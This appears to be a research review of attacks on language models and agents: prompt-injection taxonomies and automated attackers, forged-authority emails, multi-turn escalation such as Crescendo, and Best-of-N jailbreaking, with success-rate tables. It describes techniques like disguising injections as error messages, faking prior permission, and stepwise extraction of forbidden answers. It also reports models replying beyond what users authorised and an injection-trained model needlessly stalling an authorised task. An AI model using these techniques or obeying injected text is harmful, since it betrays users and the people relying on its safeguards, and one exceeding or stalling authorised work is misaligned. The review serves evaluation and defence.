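Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for less robust models. Another possible explanation is that the 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 may come from the easiest scenarios, since participants broke it in only a minority of them. Attacks written for easy scenarios would do well on any model. Comparing attacks developed against different models within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations. Participants could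 also reuse what had worked on one model when they attacked the next, which would make attacks look more transferable.

Attacks that succeeded in the competition did not always work again on the same model. On the second run, at least half of the attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models succeeded again, but many of the original successes may still have depended partly on luck.

The overall transfer rates also need care, because most of the 2,679 attacks came from the weaker models. Only 44 came from Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The whole collection succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro has an advantage because nobody had written any of the attacks for it, but this explains at most 13 of the 29 percentage points between the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own attacks make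 up 13% of the collection, so that is the largest difference they could make, even if all of them worked on the old model and none on the new one.

### How far the Arena's results apply

The 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, so the attack success rates depend heavily on a few people's skills and habits. But most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to a model's attack success rate. Model names were also hidden, which made it harder for participants to concentrate on a particular developer. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

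Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because the attackers saw so much of the conversation. That is reasonable if real attackers know less and write no better attacks. For attackers who see as much of the conversation but have more skill or patience, the rates are a lower bound.

The agent had only one turn, so an attacker could not respond to a refusal within the same conversation. Most models ran with reasoning switched off, and the organisers asked developers to turn off the separate filters that normally protect some of them. Developers have since replaced many of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment is better evidence of how attacks spread and accumulate than of how safe any agent now on sale is.

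### AutoPI and the kinds of injection

The earlier benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, in which an agent reads planted instructions while handling work such as email, bank transfers and travel bookings. Its injections come from fixed templates, and a program checks whether the harmful action took place.

A fixed set of injections can make an agent look safer than it is. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that resisted fixed ones, and the set may contain only a few kinds of injection. Damianakis and Psounis classify injections by what an attacker can change in the text while keeping the harmful request the same. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes.

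| Part of the text that the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Presenting the harmful action as one more step of the user's task |
| Its apparent source | Imitating a system message or the result of a tool call |
| How easy it is to read | Encoding, translating or splitting up the instruction |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency |
| The situation | Placing the request in a game or a story |
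| The form of the response | Dictating how the reply begins, or forbidding a refusal |

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 narrower sub-techniques. An attack can belong to several classes, and the median template in the benchmarks the researchers labelled belongs to two. The researchers present six as a working approximation. None of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class, although about half of those categories concern other things, such as the attacker's goal.

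Damianakis and Psounis found that the usual agent benchmarks contain only two to four of the six classes. AgentDojo's templates, for example, include no fictional situations or constraints on the form of the response. In an earlier competition against a defended email assistant, 69% of the sampled attacks made the instruction harder to read, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. The competition figure mainly shows what people tried, since only about 2% of submissions to that competition and a similar one succeeded.

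Missing classes matter because an attacker needs only one that works. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best attack from class c. A test that covers only some classes, T, can at most reveal

min over c in T of R_c

This is never lower than the minimum over all six classes, so the test overstates robustness unless T includes the weakest one.

AutoPI uses the taxonomy as a checklist for its search. It can begin with a benchmark's own template. It then goes through 132 sub-techniques (the 131 in PIAtlas and one added entry). For each, a language model writes a single line that pursues the harmful goal using that sub-technique. AutoPI inserts the line and runs the agent once, and the benchmark's program checks the result. If every line fails, a second model call diagnoses why each one failed, for instance because the agent treated it as ordinary data, and the first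 model uses the diagnosis to write three new versions with the same sub-technique. A full search takes 529 attempts (one for the template and four for each of the 132 sub-techniques), but the search normally stops at the first success.

In one AgentDojo scenario, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The attacker controls text on the article's web page and wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. AutoPI's seventh attempt, which disguised the instruction as an error message, worked. It belongs to the class of injections that imitate a trusted source.

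A second strategy repeatedly rewrites the benchmark's template, up to 600 times, instead of using the checklist. The table compares both strategies with two other automated attackers. PIMiner collects a library of attack strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill trains a language model to attack by rewarding successful attacks. The target is Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. ASR here is the share of *scenarios* with at least one success, so it is not comparable with the Arena's per-attempt rates.

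| Attacker | ASR on AgentDojo (%) | Techniques with a success, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4 | 5 |
| AutoPI, checklist | 42.9 | 31 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 | 22 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 68.2 | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1 | 21 |

The attack success rates in the ASR column come from runs in which the adaptive attackers had roughly equal computing, with slightly less for the rewriting strategy. This allowed 529 attempts per scenario for the checklist but 41 for Climbing the Hill. The technique counts come from longer runs of the two rival strategies.

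Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios but used a narrow range of methods, and over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. The checklist broke about half as many scenarios but found many more kinds of working attack. The higher attack success rate is more useful to someone who wants to know whether an agent can be broken at all, while the wider range is more useful to a developer who needs examples for training.

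AutoPI covers more techniques partly because the taxonomy that guides its search is also used to count the results. Damianakis and Psounis therefore had another model label every successful text, with the attacker's identity hidden. When they compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner. They also measured the variety of the texts with two embedding models, which did not use the taxonomy. AutoPI tied with PIMiner on one and trailed on the other, but it led on both when the researchers left out the scenarios that the fixed template could already break. The claim that AutoPI finds more varied attacks is therefore well supported for the harder scenarios and weaker overall.

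On Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, the attackers broke too few scenarios to be ranked. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's attack success rate was "between 20% and 50% higher" than that of the other adaptive attackers. AutoPI's checklist broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each broke 5. The 50% figure comes from a smaller set, on which the counts were 6 and 4. The fixed template alone broke 4 of the 97, so hundreds of further attempts per scenario added two.

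The researchers also ran AutoPI on the Arena's 41 scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The checklist broke 14 scenarios, compared with 16 for PIMiner and 15 for Climbing the Hill. AgentDojo's template, reused unchanged, broke none. A fixed text that works in one benchmark can be useless in another, even against the same model.

An agent may also resist an injection only because it cannot do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check in which the agent is given the harmful task as an ordinary user request. If the agent still fails, its failure to follow the injection is not evidence of robustness.

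### When outside data should influence the agent

The rule that an agent should treat d only as information works well for a marketing email that tries to hide a deadline, but less well when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. A user may ask an agent to follow the installation steps in a manual, or to book a trip once the department head approves it by email. An agent that ignored all instructions and approvals in d would pass every test described so far but couldn't do either task.

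Training a model to resist injections can also stop it from completing tasks that the user has authorised. *RAISED* (2026) describes a model that could use its tools to look up a verification code and complete an authorised password change. After the training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish the task by itself. Some newer benchmarks test for this problem. AgentDyn, for example, includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026).

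Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, changed the user's request while keeping the email the same. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails. In each pair, one email claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, and the other makes an ordinary request. The user asks either for a summary only, in which case the assistant should not send anything, or for a reply. The table shows how often two models sent a reply. SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections.

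| Model | Summary only, ordinary request | Summary only, claimed authority | User asked for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | Over 97% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | Over 99% |

The claim of authority made little difference. Both models often replied when the user had asked only for a summary, and the model with the extra training did so more often. Yet neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 conventional injections from the earlier email competition. A model that resisted conventional injections could therefore still go beyond what the user had asked for. The test may be somewhat harsh, because the system prompt allowed the assistant to act on requests that matched verifiable company policy, and many of the replies would only have confirmed receipt of a document.

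A language model wrote more persuasive emails to make a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reply without permission. It had three series of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to make up an earlier message in which the user gave permission and quote it in the email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the invented permission as real.

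Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can solve this problem completely. Suppose an agent receives an email saying that the department head has approved a refund, and it cannot check whether this is true. The agent sees the same thing whether the approval is genuine or forged, so it must pay with the same probability q in both cases. It wrongly refuses a genuine approval with probability 1 − q and wrongly pays on a forged one with probability q. These error rates add up to 1, so an agent that pays on only 1% of such forgeries must refuse 99% of the genuine approvals that look the same.

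The argument assumes that the agent cannot tell the situations apart, and its proof does not show how often that is true. Agents can sometimes ask the user, check a cryptographic signature or consult a company record. In Zscaler's tests, two models judged a fake copy of a cryptocurrency service to be genuine when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did so when it could also see the real site. Injection tests should therefore also report how much evidence the agent had available.

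Clearer instructions from the user can also help. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email made two requests. The user had authorised the first but not the second, which was to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside contact in 65% of the scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero.

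Sellers present a different difficulty because they have every right to write about their own products. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller adds instructions to a product's page telling the agent to favour the product, connect it with the user's known preferences and offer help setting it up. The seller knows nothing about the user and changes no facts about the product. The final recommendation can be accurate and relevant, so a judge who reads only it may find nothing wrong.

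Wang and colleagues compared users' decisions when the assistant read neutral text with the same decisions when it read a seller's instructions. They used GPT-5 as the assistant and six other language-model set-ups to simulate the users. The instructions increased the share of simulated users who chose the seller's product by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in a second and 33.7 in a third. Real users might respond differently, but the design can detect an influence that no single response reveals, because it measures how often the choice changes when only the seller's text is changed.

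An attacker may not need to write an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) studies false data disguised as trusted information, such as a forged record of where a message came from. An agent misled by this data can faithfully carry out the user's request and still do what the attacker wants. A filter that looks only for instructions in d would miss the false data. The study found that several widely used products were vulnerable to such data, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, where attackers could use it to run their own code.

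## Gradual steering over several turns

Unlike the participants in the Arena, a user who wants a chatbot to break its rules can keep talking after a refusal and base each message on the last reply. In multi-turn escalation, the user approaches a forbidden request in steps.

### From a prompt to a strategy

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for such attacks, write the model's reply at turn t as

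r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

M is the model, q_t is the user's latest message, and H_{t−1} is the history of all earlier messages and replies. After each exchange, the new message and reply become part of the history.

For example, a bookshop's AI assistant has instructions not to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, and it refuses when a customer asks for the name. The customer starts again by asking for a list of the suspects, which the assistant gives. The second message asks whose alibis hold up, and the reply clears all but two people. The third asks which of those two attends the wedding in the last chapter. The assistant names one of them, so the customer knows the other is the murderer.

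The customer never asked who the murderer was, and the assistant never named one. The third message would make no sense alone, because "those two" refers to something in H₂. If the assistant had declined to discuss the alibis, the customer could have asked for a summary of a late chapter instead. A judge would need the whole history to recognise that the assistant had broken its rule, because the last reply alone would look like a remark about a wedding.

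What the attacker chooses is therefore a strategy π, a rule that gives the next message for every possible history. S(x) is the set of strategies that the test allows for a forbidden request x, and the tester looks for

max over π in S(x) of Pr[J(H_T) = 1]

where T is the last turn and J is 1 if the judge finds a violation in the conversation. Many tests apply J to the last reply only.

There are many more possible strategies than scripts. If the attacker can choose from ten messages at each turn, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible scripts of three messages. If the model can either help or refuse in response to each message, a strategy has to specify one opening message, a second message for each of the two possible replies, and a third for each of the four possible pairs of replies. That makes seven choices, so there are 10⁷ = 10,000,000 possible strategies.

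Some attacks still use fixed scripts. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write all the messages in advance, and they point out that a single-turn attack is a script with one message. Also allowing longer scripts therefore can't lower the worst-case risk if the judge stays the same, but a particular attack method may still do worse with more turns, since it tries only a tiny part of S(x). Reacting to the model's replies can also make an attack less effective. Feng and colleagues describe a conversation in which harmless replies led the attacker from the aim of breaking into someone's computer to a discussion of the ethics of hacking.

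### Crescendo then and now

The best-known method of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with harmless questions about a subject and moves toward the forbidden request in small steps, building each message on the model's replies. If the model refuses, Crescendo revises the message and tries again. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites original success rates of 98% on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro, but doesn't give the number of attempts behind them.

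Newer models resist Crescendo much better. In *SEMA-Auto*, published in October 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues gave Crescendo one conversation for each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The judge read only the last reply. They also trained their own attacker separately against each model. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Crescendo | Attacker trained against that model |
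|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 47.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.8% | 38.4% |

A developer who tested GPT-6 Astra only with Crescendo would conclude that it had almost no problem with escalation, but the trained attacker succeeded ten times as often. The limit of one conversation per request doesn't count the conversations this attacker had with the target during training, and an attacker without that access might do little better than Crescendo. Training also doesn't guarantee success, since TRACE, another attacker trained against GPT-6 Astra, reached a success rate of only 3.8%.

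### Five attacks under the same limits

Published multi-turn attacks come with their own budgets and judges, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Zhang, Wei and colleagues rebuilt five of them from interchangeable modules:

- The attack strategy is the general plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
- Prompt generation turns the plan into messages, either all in advance or one at a time in response to the model.
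- The evaluation function is the judge that scores replies while the attack is running.
- Prompt refinement rewrites a message that has failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. All five then ran with a limit of ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The researchers scored the attacks with each attack's own judge, and also counted how often three different judges agreed that an attack had succeeded. The table gives the share of behaviours for which each attack succeeded, averaged over the four models.

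| Attack | Own budget, own judge (%) | Equal budget, own judge (%) | Own budget, three judges (%) | Equal budget, three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7 | 68.4 | 38.9 | 32.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| XTeaming | 77.8 | 54.5 | 62.3 | 45.8 |
| Crescendo | 57.9 | 58.8 | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0 | 23.8 | 34.0 | 16.7 |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first, while Chain of Attack fell from first to third. Crescendo leads XTeaming by an average of only three points, and XTeaming did better on GPT-5 (25.2% against 18.3%). Crescendo also scored five points higher on GPT-4o with the smaller budget than with the larger one, presumably by chance, which suggests that a three-point average lead means little.

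Some attacks depended mainly on their budget and others on their judge. ActorBreaker lost 29 points under the equal budget, probably because it works by switching between approaches. Foot-in-the-Door lost only four points under that budget, but 66 when three judges had to agree. Its own judge evidently accepted many replies that the others rejected.

Scoring by three judges may be somewhat unfair to Foot-in-the-Door. An attack normally stops when its own judge reports success, so a lenient judge can end the conversation on a reply that stricter judges reject, when a few more messages might have produced one they accept. Using the strict judges to decide when every attack stops would show how much this affects the scores.

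To find out which module mattered most, the researchers started from Crescendo and replaced one module at a time with versions from the other attacks. Changing prompt generation lowered success the most, while changing refinement or flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and XTeaming both write each message after seeing the previous reply, which may explain why they did best. The result could depend on the starting point, because the other attacks' prompt generators were paired with modules designed for Crescendo. But a combination of Crescendo's prompt generation with XTeaming's refinement and flow control beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models, so the analysis identified modules that also work outside their original attacks.

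XTeaming prepares a list of different strategies, whereas Crescendo follows a single strategy and its attempts vary only through random sampling. The two reached similar success rates over repeated runs when the other modules were held fixed. The number of named strategies in a test is therefore a poor guide to how much of S(x) the test covers.

### How attackers spread out a request

*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) classifies 45 published methods by how the attacker organises the harmful intent. A method can belong to more than one group.

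| Group | What the attacker does | What a monitor usually has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses early messages to make a later one seem acceptable | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | Keeps the aim fixed and plans or revises the route to it | The whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Explores several related conversations and follows up what works | The related conversations together |
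| Session splitting | Gets harmless-looking parts from separate conversations and combines them | All the conversations involved |

The bookshop customer used dialogue escalation. If the customer had asked each question in a new chat, with the suspects' names filled in, that would have been session splitting. A monitor that reads one chat at a time would have nothing to detect, and each member of S(x) would be a plan for several conversations. Li and colleagues found no implementations of branching or splitting that suited controlled experiments, so their tests cover only the other two groups.

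One experiment tested whether the order of the messages matters. The attacker asked seven older open models a series of questions, graded by how malicious they were, before making the harmful request. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded on 82% of requests when the questions became steadily more malicious, 46% when mild questions were repeated, and 48% when the order was random. A steady rise was never worse than the alternatives, but repeating mild questions worked equally well on both Vicuna models, and a random order worked equally well on Mistral.

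The best pace also differed between models. With four steps and the same end point, an even rise succeeded on 68% of requests for Llama 3 and 100% for Qwen2. A schedule that paused early and finished with a larger jump succeeded on 96% for Llama 3 and 28% for Qwen2. Llama 3 therefore looks safer than Qwen2 under the even schedule but less safe under the delayed one. On the delayed schedule, the success rate against Qwen2 was 54% two rounds before the end, so the comparison also depends on which reply the judge scores.

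It is less clear how much an attacker gains by reacting to replies. Li and colleagues compared three versions of XTeaming with the same limits on turns and retries. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 54% with a fixed plan, 64% with adjustments based on feedback, and 82% with agents that revised the plan. The more reactive versions also had more planning resources, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reacting. In the *SEMA-Auto* tests, the scripts from *SEMA* succeeded on 67% of HarmBench requests, averaged over five models, compared with 43% for Crescendo. A well-trained attacker that follows a script can evidently beat an untrained one that reacts to replies. The newer attacker, which also reacts, reached 82%.

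### Whether turns add more than extra attempts

A five-turn conversation gives the attacker five chances to obtain a harmful reply instead of one. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn. If five independent prompts each succeeded 35% of the time, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of cases. Assuming independence overestimates this rate, because some requests are harder than others, but the two reported figures still give little reason to think that the conversation itself helped. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier comparison, ran each prompt only once, and its limitations section notes that chance may have affected the size of the differences.

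The scoring rule can increase the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-prompt ones. *SEMA-Auto* reports HarmBench results scored in two ways, by the last reply alone and by whether any of the first ten replies is harmful. The GOAT attack's average success rate over five models is 17.6% when only the last reply counts and 63.0% when any reply counts, while Crescendo's rises from 42.8% to 47.9%. The two sets of results cannot all come from the same conversations, because one attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 mini is lower when any reply counts. Counting any harmful reply suits tests of a rule the model must follow in every turn, but it gives longer conversations more chances to succeed, so a single-prompt attack should get as many tries for the comparison to be fair.

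*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns that cover 2,665 harmful requests. The conversations succeeded more often than single prompts for the same requests, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts had succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised success rates by up to 44.8 percentage points.

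Several features of this comparison favour the conversations. A different program wrote the single prompts. Apart from an initial set drawn from older benchmarks, *MultiBreak* included only conversations that had already succeeded in at least 75% of trials on four open models, scored by the same two judges used for the main results. Choosing the categories where single prompts did worst also exaggerates the gain, because some of those low scores will be due to bad luck.

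A smaller test in the same study used 50 new requests and three models. The original requests succeeded 10% of the time on average, compared with 17.5% for conversations of two to six turns and 16.5% for conversations of seven to ten turns. The gain was modest and did not increase in the longer conversations. Some of it may have come from rewording the requests rather than from spreading them over several turns.

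The choice of judge affects *MultiBreak*'s results more than the number of turns. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, counted 83.3% of the conversations with DeepSeek-7B as successes and 74.8% of those with GPT-4.1 mini. With a small GPT model as the judge, the rates were 26.6% and 80.4%, which reverses the order of the two models. When people labelled a sample of DeepSeek-7B's replies, their labels matched Llama Guard's on 77% of them and a GPT judge's on 13%, because the GPT judge missed most of the harmful replies. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, the GPT judge's labels matched people's more often than Llama Guard's did.

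Li and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They compared Foot-in-the-Door escalation with a conversation of similar length in which the attacker repeated the request in slightly different words.

| Model | Asked once | Repeated | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

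Repetition barely helped, so extra turns alone cannot explain the success of escalation. But repetition is a weak comparison because the messages differed little and each followed the model's own refusals, which may have made another refusal more likely. In *MT-JailBench*, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree, so a stricter judge might considerably shrink the gap between escalation and repetition.

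An attacker with five tries would do better to use five quite different prompts, each in a new conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, in which PAIR, a single-prompt attack, can query the target up to five times and use the replies to improve its next prompt, without showing the target the earlier attempts. Equal access also matters when comparing single-prompt attacks, since He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Fair ASR* that the ranking of two attacks reversed when their shared limit rose from 5 calls to 100.

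Ha and colleagues took the opposite approach and combined several turns into one. They started with 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model, and put all the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python code. The model answered them all in one response. The table gives the share of conversations, or of converted prompts, that produced a harmful response.

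| Model | Conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.5 points comes from comparing the best of three single prompts with one conversation, which gives the single-prompt side three attempts. Taken one at a time, the three prompt formats raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in six, with an average change of about +2 points. On these models, putting a conversation's content into a single prompt worked about as well as spreading it over several turns.

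The scoring made the converted prompts look somewhat stronger than they were. The judge read only the last reply of each conversation but the whole response to each converted prompt, so a harmful answer to an earlier message could count only for the converted prompts. The threshold for success was also low, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of responses with the maximum score fell after conversion in ten of the twelve comparisons.

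The conversion also starts from scripts that people developed over several turns. It shows that a finished script often works as a single message, but not that an attacker could have found the script without a conversation. The messages were fixed in both conditions, so the experiment could not measure how much an attacker gains by reacting to a new model. Some tactics, such as telling the model to continue after it refused, worked less well in a single message.

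*David vs. Goliath* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it trained the same kind of attacker in two settings, one limited to a single message and one allowing up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the peak success rate was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The paper reports one training run for each setting, so this small difference may be due to chance.

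A large average gain can also come from a single technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested agents that authorise payments. At its middle difficulty levels, 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts, a roughly fourteenfold increase in the success rate. One category of attack, the use of forged receipts, accounted for 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes. Without that category, 9 of 36,020 single-turn attempts and 18 of 34,253 multi-turn attempts succeeded.

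A cleaner experiment would give the same attacker the same number of calls and change only whether the model sees the earlier exchanges. Until someone runs it on current models, how much an attacker gains from using several turns is uncertain. The gain is probably real for some models and tactics, but smaller than most published gaps between single prompts and conversations.

### Drift without an attacker

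Conversations can also go wrong without an attacker. Users often leave out details and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Here S(x) contains different ways of delivering the same information, and the protected property is the quality of the answer.

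Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it when new information arrived. Most of the drop came from a wider gap between good and bad runs of the same task, and less from a decline in the best runs. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the information into one prompt, which suggests that spreading it over several turns caused most of the loss. By contrast, many of the jailbreaks that Ha and colleagues converted from several turns to one message worked just as well. The tested models are now at least a year and a half old, so the drop may be different for newer models.

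Another kind of drift can begin after a correct answer, when the user says the answer is wrong, gives no reason, and repeats this for several turns. If the model abandons the correct answer 5% of the time at each turn, it will keep that answer through ten turns in only about 60% of conversations (0.95¹⁰). A tester should apply the same pressure to wrong answers, so that a model that never changes its answer does not get a perfect score. Some conversations should instead contain only a neutral request to check the work, since a few answers will change even without disagreement.

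## Random variation compared with an attacker who searches

Two testers can attack the same model with the same requests and perturbation set S(x) and still report very different success rates, because each chooses which of the allowed texts to try. A tester who draws texts at random will mostly find common failures, while one who learns from failed attempts can also find rare ones.

### Best-of-N

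An attacker who can make many attempts can repeat a request with random changes until a version works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each try, a program made a new set of random changes, scrambling letters, switching capitals and altering individual characters, but kept the request readable. The attack on a request ended when a judge model found a harmful reply, or after 10,000 tries.

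The changes resemble the typing errors in Brittlebench, but here the attack succeeds on a request if even one of 10,000 tries produces a harmful reply. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds.

When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them. With random changes, it gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 tries each and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% within 100 tries per request, in a run that cost $9, and 89% within 10,000. Developers have long since replaced both models, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

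Some of the successes depended on randomness in the model's sampling. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the replies were harmful. But the random changes to the prompts also helped. With 500 tries per request, they produced between 3.5 and 22 times the attack success rate of repeating the unchanged text, depending on the model.

The tries also have to differ from each other. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the 100 tries in their first run amounted to little more than one, because they had sent the same prompt each time to a model that always picked its most likely output. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries. The result should be close to 1 unless a defence keeps returning the same refusal.

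### How success grows with the number of tries

Suppose a model fails on a request 0.1% of the time. After 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. A tester who stopped after ten tries would miss the problem 99% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, it will count 63% of requests as broken after 1,000 tries at each, even if the model refused every time. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand.

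This calculation gives every request the same chance of failure, but some requests are more likely to fail than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the chance θ as varying between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. For example, Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1% and a density of 99(1 − θ)^98, so most requests have a below-average chance of failure and a few have a much higher one.

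A request with chance θ survives N tries with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over all requests gives

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^N × 99(1 − θ)^98 dθ = 99 / (99 + N)

The expected success rate after N tries is therefore N / (99 + N).

| Tries per request | Success if every request has a 1% chance | Success if chances follow Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% |
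| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 91.0% |

The two cases look the same in a test with one try per request. But to break 95% of the requests, the attacker needs 299 tries per request in the first case and 1,881 in the second. For a given average success rate, variation between requests always lowers the expected success of repeated tries, because the attacker soon breaks the easy requests and the hard ones remain.

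Real results can be more uneven than Beta(1, 99). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%.

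When some requests are easier to break than others, success rates on single tries can also make two defences look further apart than they are. Zhang and colleagues made 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. One defence, which asks the model to check the request before answering, stopped 99.8% of single tries. A separate filter stopped 95.6%, so it let through about 22 times as many. But the attacker broke 12 requests under the first defence and 10 under the second. If every request had been equally likely to get through on each try, the attacker would have broken about 18 and 99. The filter's failures were concentrated in a few requests that repeatedly got past it.

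### Predicting success beyond the tested budget

Testing 10,000 tries per request is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a smaller test. Hughes and colleagues fitted a *power law*, a curve that becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Predictions of the attack success rate (ASR) after 10,000 tries on text, based on the first 1,000, had an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They were usually too low for models with a high final ASR.

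The Beta model gives a similar law for the share of requests that remain unbroken. If α is the first parameter of the Beta distribution, that share falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). Feng and colleagues estimate α from a small test with n tries per request and then predict

ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests are broken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. In tests on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method projects each request's observed success rate forward, so it treats any request that survived the first 100 tries as unbreakable. Its average error was 12.04 points.

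Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of tries allowed. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack when each had one try per request, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, by one judge's count, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attack on 75%.

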